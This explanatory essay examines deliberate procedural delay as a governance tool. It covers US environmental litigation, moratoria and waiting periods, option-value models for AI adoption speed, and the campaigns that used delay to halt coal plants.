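# Deliberate Procedural Delay as a Way to Govern Fast-Moving Technologies

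## What procedural delay is and how it can change an outcome

Procedural delay means holding back a project or technology through lawsuits, reviews, permits or waiting periods, without deciding whether it should ever go ahead. Governments, courts, campaigners and rival companies all use it, sometimes openly and sometimes while giving another reason. It has held up power lines, medicines, genetically modified crops and company mergers, and since 2025 local permit freezes have extended it to the data centers that run artificial intelligence. Defenders expect time to settle a dispute that argument has not settled. Critics reply that delay mostly costs money and usually leaves the dispute unresolved.

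Much of the law behind procedural delay is American. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, but does not require them to choose the cleanest option. More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Fewer than 1% of the reviews are environmental impact statements, the longest form, but these cover most big infrastructure.

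A ban differs from a delay because it decides whether the project may happen. Neglect differs because nobody intends the wait to achieve anything, such as when an application sits in a drawer. Ordinary slowness is the time a process takes with the staff and rules it has. In practice, deliberate delay can be hard to distinguish from neglect or slowness, because an understaffed agency and an obstructive one can take equally long, and motive is hard to prove from outside. A more useful sign than motive is an exit condition, meaning a stated event, finding or date that ends the delay.

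Proposals on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, show why the condition for lifting a moratorium matters. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* reports that at the end of 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium that would lift only on a scientific and political consensus. They also recommended a global agreement against deployment but gave no condition for lifting it, which makes that agreement hard to distinguish from a ban.

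### The instruments

A lawsuit can delay an activity if the court grants an injunction, an order that stops the activity while a judge hears the case or until someone fixes a defect. In the United States, anyone adversely affected by a federal decision can sue, but suing does not by itself stop anything. To halt work before trial, the plaintiff must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer harm that no later remedy could repair, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order is in the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of such harm is not enough.

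A temporary restraining order typically expires within 14 days, and a preliminary injunction lasts until judgment. The Congressional Research Service notes that even a "permanent" injunction over a faulty environmental review may end once the agency corrects the review.

When a judge finds an environmental review inadequate, the judge can remand it, which means the agency must redo the faulty part. Remand alone does not stop work on the project. The work loses its legal authorization only if the judge also vacates, or cancels, the approval that rested on the review. Judges have long treated cancellation as the ordinary remedy, though many weigh the seriousness of the error against the disruption that cancelling would cause.

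When a court finds an environmental review deficient, the project may keep operating or remain unbuilt. In 2019 the utility Dominion Energy switched on a power line across Virginia's James River after more than seven years of permitting. Three days later an appeals court found the environmental review deficient and cancelled the permit. A lower-court judge then let the permit stand during the new study, and the line kept running. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, reports that the study was still unfinished in February 2026. The institute, a think tank that wants to make building easier, chose the case to support that position. In Utah, federal regulators approved an 88-mile oil railway in December 2021 after a review of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court cancelled the approval because the review included too little about drilling and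 refining elsewhere. Construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2025.

In that decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Court called the act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (opinion reproduced by the law firm Rieders Travis). The justices added, in a passage that does not bind lower courts, that a court need not cancel a project's approval over a flawed review unless a fuller review might have changed the agency's decision. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reports that judges have since tended to send reviews back to agencies without cancelling approvals. A successful lawsuit is therefore less likely to delay a project.

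**A withheld permit.** Unlike a review, which informs a decision, a permit authorizes the work. A large project may need permits from federal, state and local authorities, and any one of them can hold up the rest. The official in charge starts the delay by asking the applicant for more information or by not signing. The delay ends when the authority grants or refuses the permit, or when the applicant gives up. Because no judge need be involved, this is the least visible of the instruments and the one that looks most like neglect.

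A law can delay a project by requiring a review, and also limit how long that review takes. Since 2023, US agencies have had two years to complete an environmental impact statement and one year for the shorter environmental assessment. An agency that cannot finish in time may extend the deadline by as much as it needs, in consultation with the applicant. Only the project's sponsor can sue over a missed deadline under this provision, so opponents who want a longer review have to challenge its quality instead. Using the latest government data, the Institute for Progress puts the median time for a full statement at more than four years. It also suspects that faster reviews will be easier to challenge in court, which could move the delay to a later stage without shortening it.

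A **moratorium** is a temporary halt to approvals or activity, with or without an end date. A legislature, an agency, a county board or a group of treaty states can impose one, and scientists have imposed them on themselves. In 1981 the agency that regulates building around Lake Tahoe, on the California–Nevada border, began suspending permit applications on sensitive land until it had written a new regional plan. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, the halt lasted 32 months, until the agency adopted the plan. Landowners sought compensation, but in 2002 the Supreme Court held that the halt did not require any. The Environmental Law Institute welcomed the ruling in *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002).

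The dissenting justices counted the delay as six years, according to the planning newsletter CP&DR, which quoted Chief Justice Rehnquist's view that so long a halt had nothing in common with traditional short moratoria. Their figure was higher because an injunction against the new plan had kept building frozen after the moratorium ended. Delays from different sources can follow one another, so the total length depends on which ones are counted together.

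A **mandatory waiting period** requires everyone who wants to do a certain thing to announce it and then wait, whether or not anybody objects. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the US antitrust authorities and usually wait 30 days before closing the deal. The period starts when the companies file and ends automatically unless the authorities extend it by asking for more information. This gives officials time to examine the merger without requiring them to find a problem.

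### How time can settle a dispute

Waiting changes an outcome only if something happens in the meantime. New evidence may emerge. American regulators were still asking for more data on thalidomide, a sedative, when doctors abroad found that it caused severe birth defects. The market may also change because a substitute gets cheaper or demand falls, as happened with many of the coal plants that American utilities proposed in the 2000s. Or people may develop safeguards. Biologists who paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed them once they had containment rules.

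Delay can change an outcome by allowing time for prices to change, knowledge to grow or safeguards to be built, but each depends on different conditions. Price changes can affect the outcome without any action by the people who impose the delay, but only if the project has thin margins and a real alternative exists. Knowledge grows only if someone, locally or elsewhere, does the research. Safeguards require an institution with money and a mandate, and if the delay provides neither, the hazards will be the same when it ends.

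More time does not help settle every dispute. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) sorts twelve historical moratoriums, on subjects from whaling to virus research, by purpose. Some serve to assess and manage a risk, some give parties time to negotiate an agreement that benefits them all, and some express a position in a conflict of principle. Better safety data will not change the mind of someone who thinks human cloning is wrong in itself, so for that person a moratorium amounts to a ban that has to be renewed.

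People who propose a halt often leave its purpose vague. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering and found that most did not explain what good the halt would do, or how.

### What can come out of a delay

**The project is cancelled.** The delay then has the same effect as a ban, although nobody decided to impose one. An earlier memo from the Institute for Progress, *Time Limit on Injunctions* (2023), describes how critics think this happens. Opponents win an injunction against a review, the agency revises it, and they win another, until the developer gives up or loses its financing. It is less clear how often this happens. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, followed 355 projects that completed an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Before development, opponents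 had sued over 28% of the projects and nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. Fewer than half of the 355 were built and operating at the time of the study. These are correlations, however. Projects also fail because their finances are weak, and a lawsuit may only affect when they fail.

**Delay can improve the project.** The developer may move a route, add a filter or pick another site. Much of this probably happens before any judge is involved, since an agency that fears a long case has a reason to give commenters some of what they ask for. The same fear can also make the agency's study longer without changing the project. Bennon and Wilson describe agencies that try to "litigation-proof" a study by covering every conceivable alternative.

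**In some cases, the project is built late but unchanged.** The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, examined 387 NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. Even in the cases agencies won, the median time from final approval to final ruling was nearly two years. Litigation lasted more than six years for 7% of projects. Developers, like Dominion on the James River, often keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge stops them, but lenders may hesitate even where the law allows construction to continue.

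Delay can displace an activity, moving it to another place or another actor, or leading something else to take over its function. Displacement is the hardest outcome to see, because a county that turns away a factory records a cancelled project while the neighboring county records a new one. If the substitute is cleaner than the blocked project, opponents gain more than they asked for, but a dirtier one leaves them with more pollution even though they won the case.

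### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of this rests on an argument David Collingridge made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easiest to control when it is young, but nobody then knows its effects well enough to decide how to control it. By the time the effects are clear, companies, workers and customers have adapted to the technology and resist change. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) divides the argument into three assumptions, about timing, knowledge and who holds power.

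Some American judges had the same worry about single projects. They used to presume that any breach of NEPA did irreparable harm, because a project becomes practically impossible to correct once it gathers momentum. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption for preliminary injunctions in the sonar case.

Delay prolongs the period in which a technology is easy to steer. In Collingridge's account, however, people discover a technology's effects largely by using it widely, so a delay that stops the use may stop the discovery too. The value of delay therefore depends largely on how the missing knowledge would arrive. Learning by waiting means gaining knowledge that comes with time even if nobody scales the technology up, for example through laboratory work or better instruments, and a long delay helps with this. Learning by doing comes only from using the technology or scaling it up, so a long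 delay holds it back. Rather than rely on waiting, Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies that they could correct easily after finding a mistake.

The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds. Parson, who co-wrote the moratorium study, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial democracies have managed many new technologies rather well because the harm came through a familiar mechanism. A new kind of factory may be hard to understand, but chemists know what its exhaust does. He treats civil aviation and nuclear power as a separate group, whose risks were hard to calculate but could be managed because engineers built in layers of protection and a limited number of competent organizations ran the equipment. The harder cases are those where the mechanism of harm is itself new, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology is a loose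 and spreading set of capabilities. Waiting can reveal the most in these cases, but it is also hardest to say what to wait for.

Artificial intelligence fits that last description, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies the control half of the dilemma to it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, asks which developments would prevent a government from restraining AI later. Some look reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies. Others look almost impossible to undo, above all progress in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. A legal cap on training compute would therefore become less effective each year unless regulators kept lowering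 it. Barnett proposes building the means of restraint now, starting with monitoring of AI chips, and leaving open whether to use them. This is an argument for spending time on safeguards, and it is persuasive only if governments build them.

Supporters and critics of delay can agree on nearly all of this and still disagree about a given case, because they answer three questions differently. The first is whether anyone uses the time, or whether the same people return two years later with the same arguments. The second is whether the activity stops, since a delay that moves it to a neighboring jurisdiction changes little besides its location. The third is whether the delay benefits the public that the procedure exists to protect, or instead a competitor, a neighbor protecting a view, or a company already in the market.

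## The argument for waiting when harm cannot be undone

Under the simple rule of cost-benefit analysis, a project with uncertain effects should go ahead if its possible gains and losses, each weighted by its probability, add up to a positive total. In 1974 economists working separately showed that this rule can fail when the project is irreversible and more information is on the way. An agency that leaves a valley alone this year can still choose next year whether to dam it, a choice it loses once the valley is flooded. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open option value, and the simple rule leaves it out.

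Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that in important cases uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefit of an activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some degree. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often. The proof holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who is indifferent between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing.

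Economists reached the same idea by studying business investment. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argued that a company should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, turned this into a full theory of when companies should buy equipment, hire staff or develop products. They treated the chance to invest like a financial option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy at a set price. Investing uses up the option, so the project has to repay both its cost and the value of the lost option.

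When a project's value moves randomly, the standard rule is to wait until that value reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost, where β is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) restates this rule for companies adopting AI. With a discount rate of 10% and expected growth of 2.5% a year, two of the paper's illustrative values, the multiple is about 1.9 at 20% annual volatility and about 2.9 at 40%. A company following the rule would therefore start a project worth twice its cost at 20% volatility but postpone it at 40%.

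### A worked example

Suppose a decision-maker can deploy a technology now or one period later. Deploying now earns 100 immediately. In the next period, the technology either earns another 100, with probability 0.8, or does irreversible harm of 600, with probability 0.2. Without discounting, the expected value of deploying now is 100 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = 60. Under the simple rule of deploying whenever expected value is positive, the decision-maker would deploy now.

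Suppose instead that the decision-maker waits one period, learns whether the technology is safe, and deploys it only if it is. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 100 = 80. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 100 but avoids an expected harm of 120, so it is worth 20 more than deploying immediately.

Waiting seldom reveals everything. If it reveals the danger only with probability q, some dangerous technologies pass the test, and waiting is worth 80 − 120(1 − q). This exceeds the 60 from deploying at once only when q is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. Waiting is worth 68 if the test catches 90% of dangers, but only 20 if it catches half. When q is below one third, finding no danger is such weak evidence of safety that deploying after the wait would lose on average, so it is better not to deploy at all.

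Waiting is worthwhile when the chance of danger, times the chance that waiting reveals it, times the size of the harm, exceeds the earnings given up. In the example, with a perfect test, the break-even chance of danger is one in six. Someone who puts the danger at 15% should deploy, and someone who puts it at 20% should wait, so two people who accept the theory can reach opposite decisions because of a small difference between estimates that neither can check.

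Economists also measure the value of waiting in two ways, which *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes. Quasi-option value, from the environmental literature, compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing. In the example, someone who learned nothing would expect to lose 40 by deploying in the second period, so they would decline and end with 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 80 − 0 = 80. Dixit and Pindyck's option value compares the best result when waiting is possible with the best result when the choice is now or never, which gives 80 − 60 = 20. Used properly, both measures lead to the same decision. Under the first, waiting is better because the 60 from deploying now is less than 80. (Strictly, the 60 must also cover any gain from deploying later without new information, which is zero here.) Under the second, any positive value favors waiting. But an advocate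 who quotes 80 as the benefit of delay overstates it fourfold, because 80 is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait.

The result depends heavily on the harm being irreversible. If deployment reveals the danger after one period and the decision-maker can then stop the harm at no cost, deploying now is worth 100 + 0.8 × 100 = 180, compared with 80 from waiting. With only an even chance of being able to stop the harm in time, deploying now is still worth 120. Waiting is better only if the chance that the harm is permanent exceeds 5/6.

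Irreversibility is hard to define because, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, time runs in one direction, so any loss is in a sense irreversible. The economists' argument depends on a narrower sense, in which acting now removes a choice that the decision-maker would want later. Even in that sense, both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. A dam destroys a valley, but a utility that builds an expensive alternative cannot recover the money, and a patient who dies waiting for a drug cannot be brought back. A sound calculation includes all of these losses.

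The theory is also clearest for yes-or-no choices. When the choice is how much to do, waiting for information does not always favor doing less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that it does whenever information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker has more flexibility to use it. It does not when people are very unwilling to consume less now in order to consume more later.

### How slowly to adopt a fast-improving technology

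Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that might prove harmful. In their model, every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur at an unknown date. If it does, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none will occur.

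If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, it is worth adopting in a given sector once

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g) + (δ − 1)N/(r − G)].

The left side is the immediate gain, the quality N of the new technology minus the quality O of the old. The right side is the expected loss. It multiplies the current belief that a disaster is coming (μ) by the rate at which it would arrive (λ) and the chance that the sector could not switch back (η). The bracket adds the old technology's output, which the sector would lose permanently, to the permanent net damage, where δ is the damage relative to output. The discount rate is r, and the old and new technologies grow at rates g and G.

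The left side grows as the new technology's lead increases, and μ falls with each year that passes without harm. Sectors where harm would be small therefore adopt the technology first, and dangerous sectors adopt it last. Adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an expected wait of 20 years. They set damages at one to five times a sector's output and give each sector an even chance of being unable to stop using the technology. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60.

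With these figures, the formula has no sector adopting for about the first 18 years in the slower case and about the first nine in the faster case. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability assigned to one coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%. These results depend on starting assumptions that nobody has measured, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not a recommended timetable.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, but only when the damage in a sector would exceed the new technology's output there. The result has two causes. Damage is proportional to capability, so a faster-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. And when output is growing quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it. With smaller damages, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

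Acemoglu and Lensman also show why companies would not choose this pace on their own. A company in the worked example that would pay for only half of the harm values deploying now at 100 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 120 and waiting at 80, so it deploys, although society would do better to wait. A tax equal to the expected harm that falls on others would correct this, but it has to differ by sector, and regulators may not know enough to set it. As a cruder alternative, they consider a procedural delay limited to the most dangerous sectors, which would be barred from using the new technology until a set date while other sectors stayed free to adopt it. They prove that, under their assumptions, some policy of this kind always improves on leaving companies alone.

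### When knowledge comes only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that evidence about the danger arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Collingridge's account, in which people mostly discover a technology's effects through wide use, would suggest that evidence arrives faster as adoption spreads.

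*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes that objection precise with a two-period model in which a planner chooses how widely society uses AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the extent of use, so society learns nothing without using it. Suppose use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 40% expects to lose 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3) and would refuse if there were nothing to learn. But full use reveals whether AI is harmful. If the planner can then withdraw a harmful technology, there is a 60% chance of gaining another 1 in the second period, worth 0.54 today at a discount factor of 0.9. The expected total is 0.34, so the planner should adopt AI in order to learn.

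Gans compares this with learning in the lab, where knowledge comes with time alone, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table gives the effect of each kind of learning on first-period use, compared with no learning. An optimistic planner expects benefits to outweigh harm on today's evidence.

| How knowledge arrives | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a moderate pessimist |
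| Through lab work and time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Waiting is therefore a good response in only some cases. When adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning more leads an optimist to adopt more slowly, however the knowledge arrives. Less obviously, a moderate pessimist who would not adopt an irreversible technology on present evidence should still allow a little of it, because limited use is the only way to find out whether the pessimism is right.

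How much a given danger shows up in the lab is an empirical question, and Gans offers some guidance. Testing before release works best when a product behaves the same way in the world as in the lab, as drugs and building materials largely do. It works badly when the effect depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial and still change behavior once millions of people use it. Students may lose motivation when AI makes assessment harder and may later gain a personal tutor, but a long delay would not show whether either will happen.

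### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Most real technologies offer both kinds of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and that learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time at a given scale. Learning may also require scale and time together, since a side effect might become visible only after enough people have used a technology for long enough. In that case, neither a short, large deployment nor a long wait with no deployment would reveal it.

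The regulator in the model knows no more than the company, and perhaps much less. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each possible rule by its result with the company that would make it turn out worst, and they choose the rule that does best on this test.

They propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it were running the project itself with only its own information, and makes that path a ceiling. The company can choose any scale below the ceiling without paying anything, but faces a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it. The ceiling rises as reassuring evidence comes in, from use or the passage of time, and stays put if the evidence turns bad. It never falls, because in the model nobody can scale a technology back down.

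Theorem 1 states that no other rule, including any scheme of taxes and subsidies, gives a better guarantee. The easy part of the proof is that the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can beat the regulator running the project itself. It is harder to show that, under the theorem's rule, the regulator never does worse than this when the company knows more.

In the worked example, a safe technology earns 100 in a single period and a dangerous one does 600 in harm. Society should hold back once the chance of danger exceeds one in seven, but a company that pays for only half of the harm holds back only once it exceeds one in four. So if this company voluntarily stops below the ceiling, its own information must put the chance of danger above one in four, and society would want it to stop too. The ceiling restrains a company that is too bold, and the company's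 private knowledge can then only improve the outcome.

Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator will stick to the rule. Regulators can be tempted to rewrite a rule halfway, and a company that expects this may speed up or slow down to influence the new version. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, then among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. A rival scheme might, for example, charge a company less as it approaches the ceiling. That would encourage the company to keep scaling up even when its private evidence was bad, and the regulator would then do better to flatten the charge and let the company stop.

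This result assumes that scaling up is irreversible, that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the ceiling, and that there is one company, with no rival outside the regulator's reach. It also assumes that the company is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it underweights harm to others or because it gains more than its share when things go well. This last assumption would fail for a vaccine maker that had to pay for every injury but captured little of the public benefit. Such a company would be too cautious, and a ceiling would not speed it up. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the ceiling should be, who should set it and how to enforce it, and most political arguments about delay concern these questions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a limit of this general kind for the most capable AI models.

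Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier work, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered only learning by doing, and arrived at a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard quota on experiments. Adding the passage of time to the model gives the regulator a reason to raise the limit in stages. It also allows for a second argument for going slowly, that people can use the time to make the technology safer. They extend the model so that a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for instance through safety research or new laws, but less easily the further it has spread. A speed limit is still the best rule in this version.

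In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the call premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The second reason is a real example of learning by doing, but the first is weaker evidence than it looks, because waiting can be the better choice beforehand even if the technology turns out to be safe. In the worked example, the technology turns out to be safe four times in five, and waiting is still the better choice.

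### Small trials as a third choice

Delay and full deployment are rarely the only options. Tewari, who works at an investment firm that focuses on AI, models a company that can deploy an AI system now, wait, or run a pilot. Deploying earns money immediately but ties the company to today's design, which may capture only part of later improvements. Waiting is free, but the company learns nothing about itself. A pilot has a cost and earns nothing directly, but the company learns things it can use later, such as how to organize its data or judge the system's output.

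Greater uncertainty about how good future systems will be makes both waiting and piloting more valuable, because a company that has not committed can avoid the bad outcomes. It does not change the value of deploying now. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the knowledge it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. If that knowledge is valuable enough, the best policy is to run a pilot early and delay committing.

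In one of Tewari's illustrations, future AI is expected to be 1.8 times as good as today's, and an early system would capture only a fifth of the improvement. Piloting is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying now −0.098. If an early system could capture four-fifths of the improvement, deploying now would be the best option, worth 0.358. The units are made up, and the example shows how the choice depends on design, not what any real company would earn.

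The company in Tewari's model worries about buying the wrong system, and the model includes no victims outside the company. This limits its lesson for public decisions, but the lesson matches what Gans found for the moderate pessimist, for whom a little use is worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman name experiments in a few sectors as the natural next step for their model. It is difficult to find a trial small enough that its failures stay contained. A county can approve one solar farm and study it, but a trial of an organism that spreads, or of software that anyone can copy, may amount to a full release.

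### What the theory requires of a real delay

The argument for waiting depends on new information arriving during the delay. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives by itself at a steady rate, but a legislature that imposes a moratorium without funding research is setting q close to zero. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, delay has no value if further information cannot resolve the ignorance, and its value otherwise is an empirical question. Safeguards developed during the delay can serve in place of information, as they did in the recombinant DNA pause.

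The findings must also be able to change the decision. In the worked example, an authority that waits and then approves the technology whatever the tests show gets −40, compared with 60 for approving it at once. An authority that waits and then refuses regardless gets 0. Waiting is valuable only if the authority acts differently on different evidence, so a delay needs an exit condition that allows for either approval or refusal. Tewari similarly argues that each company pilot project should have one observable result that leads to deployment and another that leads to abandonment, since a pilot without such a rule can become a permanent expense.

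The argument for waiting also requires that a delay postpones the harm. The models contain one planner or one company, so nobody else can deploy while the decision-maker waits. Suppose instead that a rival might deploy, that any harm would reach everyone, and that the rival would keep the earnings. In the worked example, waiting is then the worse choice if the chance that the rival deploys a dangerous version is more than one in six, even with a perfect test.

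Finally, the case for waiting weakens when testing finds no danger. Suppose the test catches 90% of dangers and finds none in the first period. The chance that the technology is dangerous then falls from 20% to about 2.4%. Waiting another period with the same test would give up nearly 100 in expected earnings to avoid about 13 in expected harm. On these numbers, the delay should end after one period if the test finds nothing. Extending it would require a new reason, such as a better test or a danger that the first test could not have detected.

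## The argument for delaying a project until the market turns against it

In the previous section's models, the purpose of waiting is to find out whether a technology is safe. Opponents of a project often use delay after they have decided they want it stopped, because they expect the developer's costs and income to change over time. A company with approvals, political support and the better legal argument may still give up if it has to wait until the project is no longer profitable.

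In *Stopping the Australian Coal Export Boom*, Hepburn, Burton and Hardy (2011) made this argument more openly than most campaigners do. They asked donors to fund lawsuits and protests that would "disrupt and delay" new mines, railways and ports, and wrote that delay would probably make at least some of the projects unviable. The mines planned for Queensland's Galilee Basin already had high costs by world standards, and a long enough delay might expose them to a worse investment climate. The campaigners promised to bring only cases with an arguable legal basis. They budgeted about 2.2 million dollars for the basic version of the campaign, which aimed to hold up tens of billions of dollars of investment.

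Campaigners justify delaying coal plants by saying that the market price of coal power leaves out the illness and warming it causes. Ted Nace, an activist who tracked American coal projects, describes this view in Global Energy Monitor's *Progress Report*, a chapter from one of his books. On this view, if coal is cheap only because other people bear part of the cost, anything that makes it more expensive is a step in the right direction. But delay is a crude substitute for a carbon tax, because a tax falls on each plant according to its emissions, while delay falls on whichever project has determined opponents. Opponents of Cape Wind, an offshore wind farm planned near Cape Cod, used the same tactic.

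### The arithmetic

Suppose a power plant costs $5 billion to build and will be worth $6 billion once it is running. Opponents delay it for three years, while construction costs rise 5% a year. The plant now costs 5 × 1.05³ = $5.79 billion to build. Over the same period, cheaper competitors cut its value by 10%, to $5.4 billion.

| | Cost ($ billion) | Value ($ billion) | Profit or loss ($ billion) |
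|---|---|---|---|
| Company builds at once | 5.00 | 6.00 | +1.00 |
| Three-year delay only | 5.79 | 6.00 | +0.21 |
| 10% fall in value only | 5.00 | 5.40 | +0.40 |
| Delay and fall in value | 5.79 | 5.40 | −0.39 |

The rise in costs or the fall in the plant's value alone would leave a profit, but together they make a loss. If the company builds at once, the plant's value can fall almost 17% before the project loses money, but after the delay it can fall only 3.5%. If the value didn't fall, costs would have to rise for about three years and nine months to wipe out the profit.

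The example assumes that costs rise faster than the plant's value. If electricity prices also rose by 5% a year, the plant would be worth $6.95 billion after three years and the company would still want to build it. Waiting would make the profit worth less today but would not turn it into a loss. Delay can also end a project whose value has not changed, because many of the things a developer needs expire, such as a land option, a lender's offer or a contract to sell the power.

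Delay can even save a company money. This plant is worth 1.2 times its cost, and under the rule that Dixit and Pindyck developed for irreversible investments, a company would often wait for a higher multiple before building. If the plant's value fell by 30% instead of 10%, a company that had built at once would have lost $0.8 billion, while one delayed by opponents would have lost only what it spent on planning and lawyers.

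Once construction is well under way, the company cannot recover what it has already spent, so it weighs only the remaining cost against the value of the finished plant. Suppose a court stops work on the same plant when it is half built and the company has spent $2.5 billion. After three years, the other half costs $2.89 billion, but the finished plant is worth $5.4 billion, so the company finishes it. The plant's value would have to fall by 52% before the company did better to walk away, or by about 90% if the plant were nine-tenths built.

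Opponents therefore need to act before the money is spent. Hepburn and colleagues called 2012 and 2013 the critical years for that reason. American records fit the prediction. In *Tracking New Coal-Fired Power Plants*, Erik Shuster (2012) of the National Energy Technology Laboratory, a federal research center, counted 2,890 megawatts of coal projects cancelled during 2011. Slightly more than half of this capacity had only been announced, the rest had some permits, and none was under construction.

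One exception is the Highwood coal plant, which a group of Montana electric cooperatives abandoned in 2009, after construction had begun and after a four-year legal campaign against it. According to Electricity Forum's *Coal plants checked by enviro campaigns, costs*, the price had doubled to more than $900 million and the cooperatives could not raise enough to finish. Most of the cost still lay ahead, and even when finishing a plant makes financial sense, a company can do so only if someone will lend it the money.

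### Opposing every new coal plant

In 2001 a White House energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney called for about 200 new coal plants. The Sierra Club, the largest grassroots environmental group in the United States, challenged one near Chicago that year and lost. MinnPost reports that Bruce Nilles, a lawyer with the club, concluded from the defeat that the club should fight every new coal plant.

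Some of the movement's funders disagreed. *How a Grassroots Rebellion Won the Nation's Biggest Climate Victory* (Hertsgaard, 2012) describes an argument between Nilles and an officer of the Joyce Foundation, a large Midwestern charity, who preferred a few lawsuits against prominent plants. The foundation's approach failed in Wisconsin in 2005, when opponents with an expensive legal case but no public campaign lost at the state supreme court. After that, campaigners combined lawsuits with packed hearings, local press coverage and testimony about costs.

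Opposing every plant also dealt with a problem the club had met early. In the Sierra Club's *The Coal Stops Here* (2011), its director recalled that volunteers first fought two plants, then a couple of dozen. Each time they won in one community, companies proposed plants elsewhere. The club made the campaign national in 2006.

A victory over one plant could make the others harder to build. Matt Leonard of the Rainforest Action Network, quoted in Orion's *Stopping Coal in Its Tracks*, said that when regulators or banks accepted a condition for one plant, campaigners elsewhere demanded at least as much. Nace writes that cancellations also worried lenders, who charged more to finance the next plant. In early 2008 Morgan Stanley, Citi and J.P. Morgan Chase said they would lend for coal plants only if utilities could show that the plants would still be profitable under future carbon limits. That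 November the appeals board of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told a regional office to deal with carbon dioxide before issuing a permit for one plant. Lester Brown of the Earth Policy Institute, writing for Common Dreams (2010), said the ruling also stalled permits for every other proposed coal plant.

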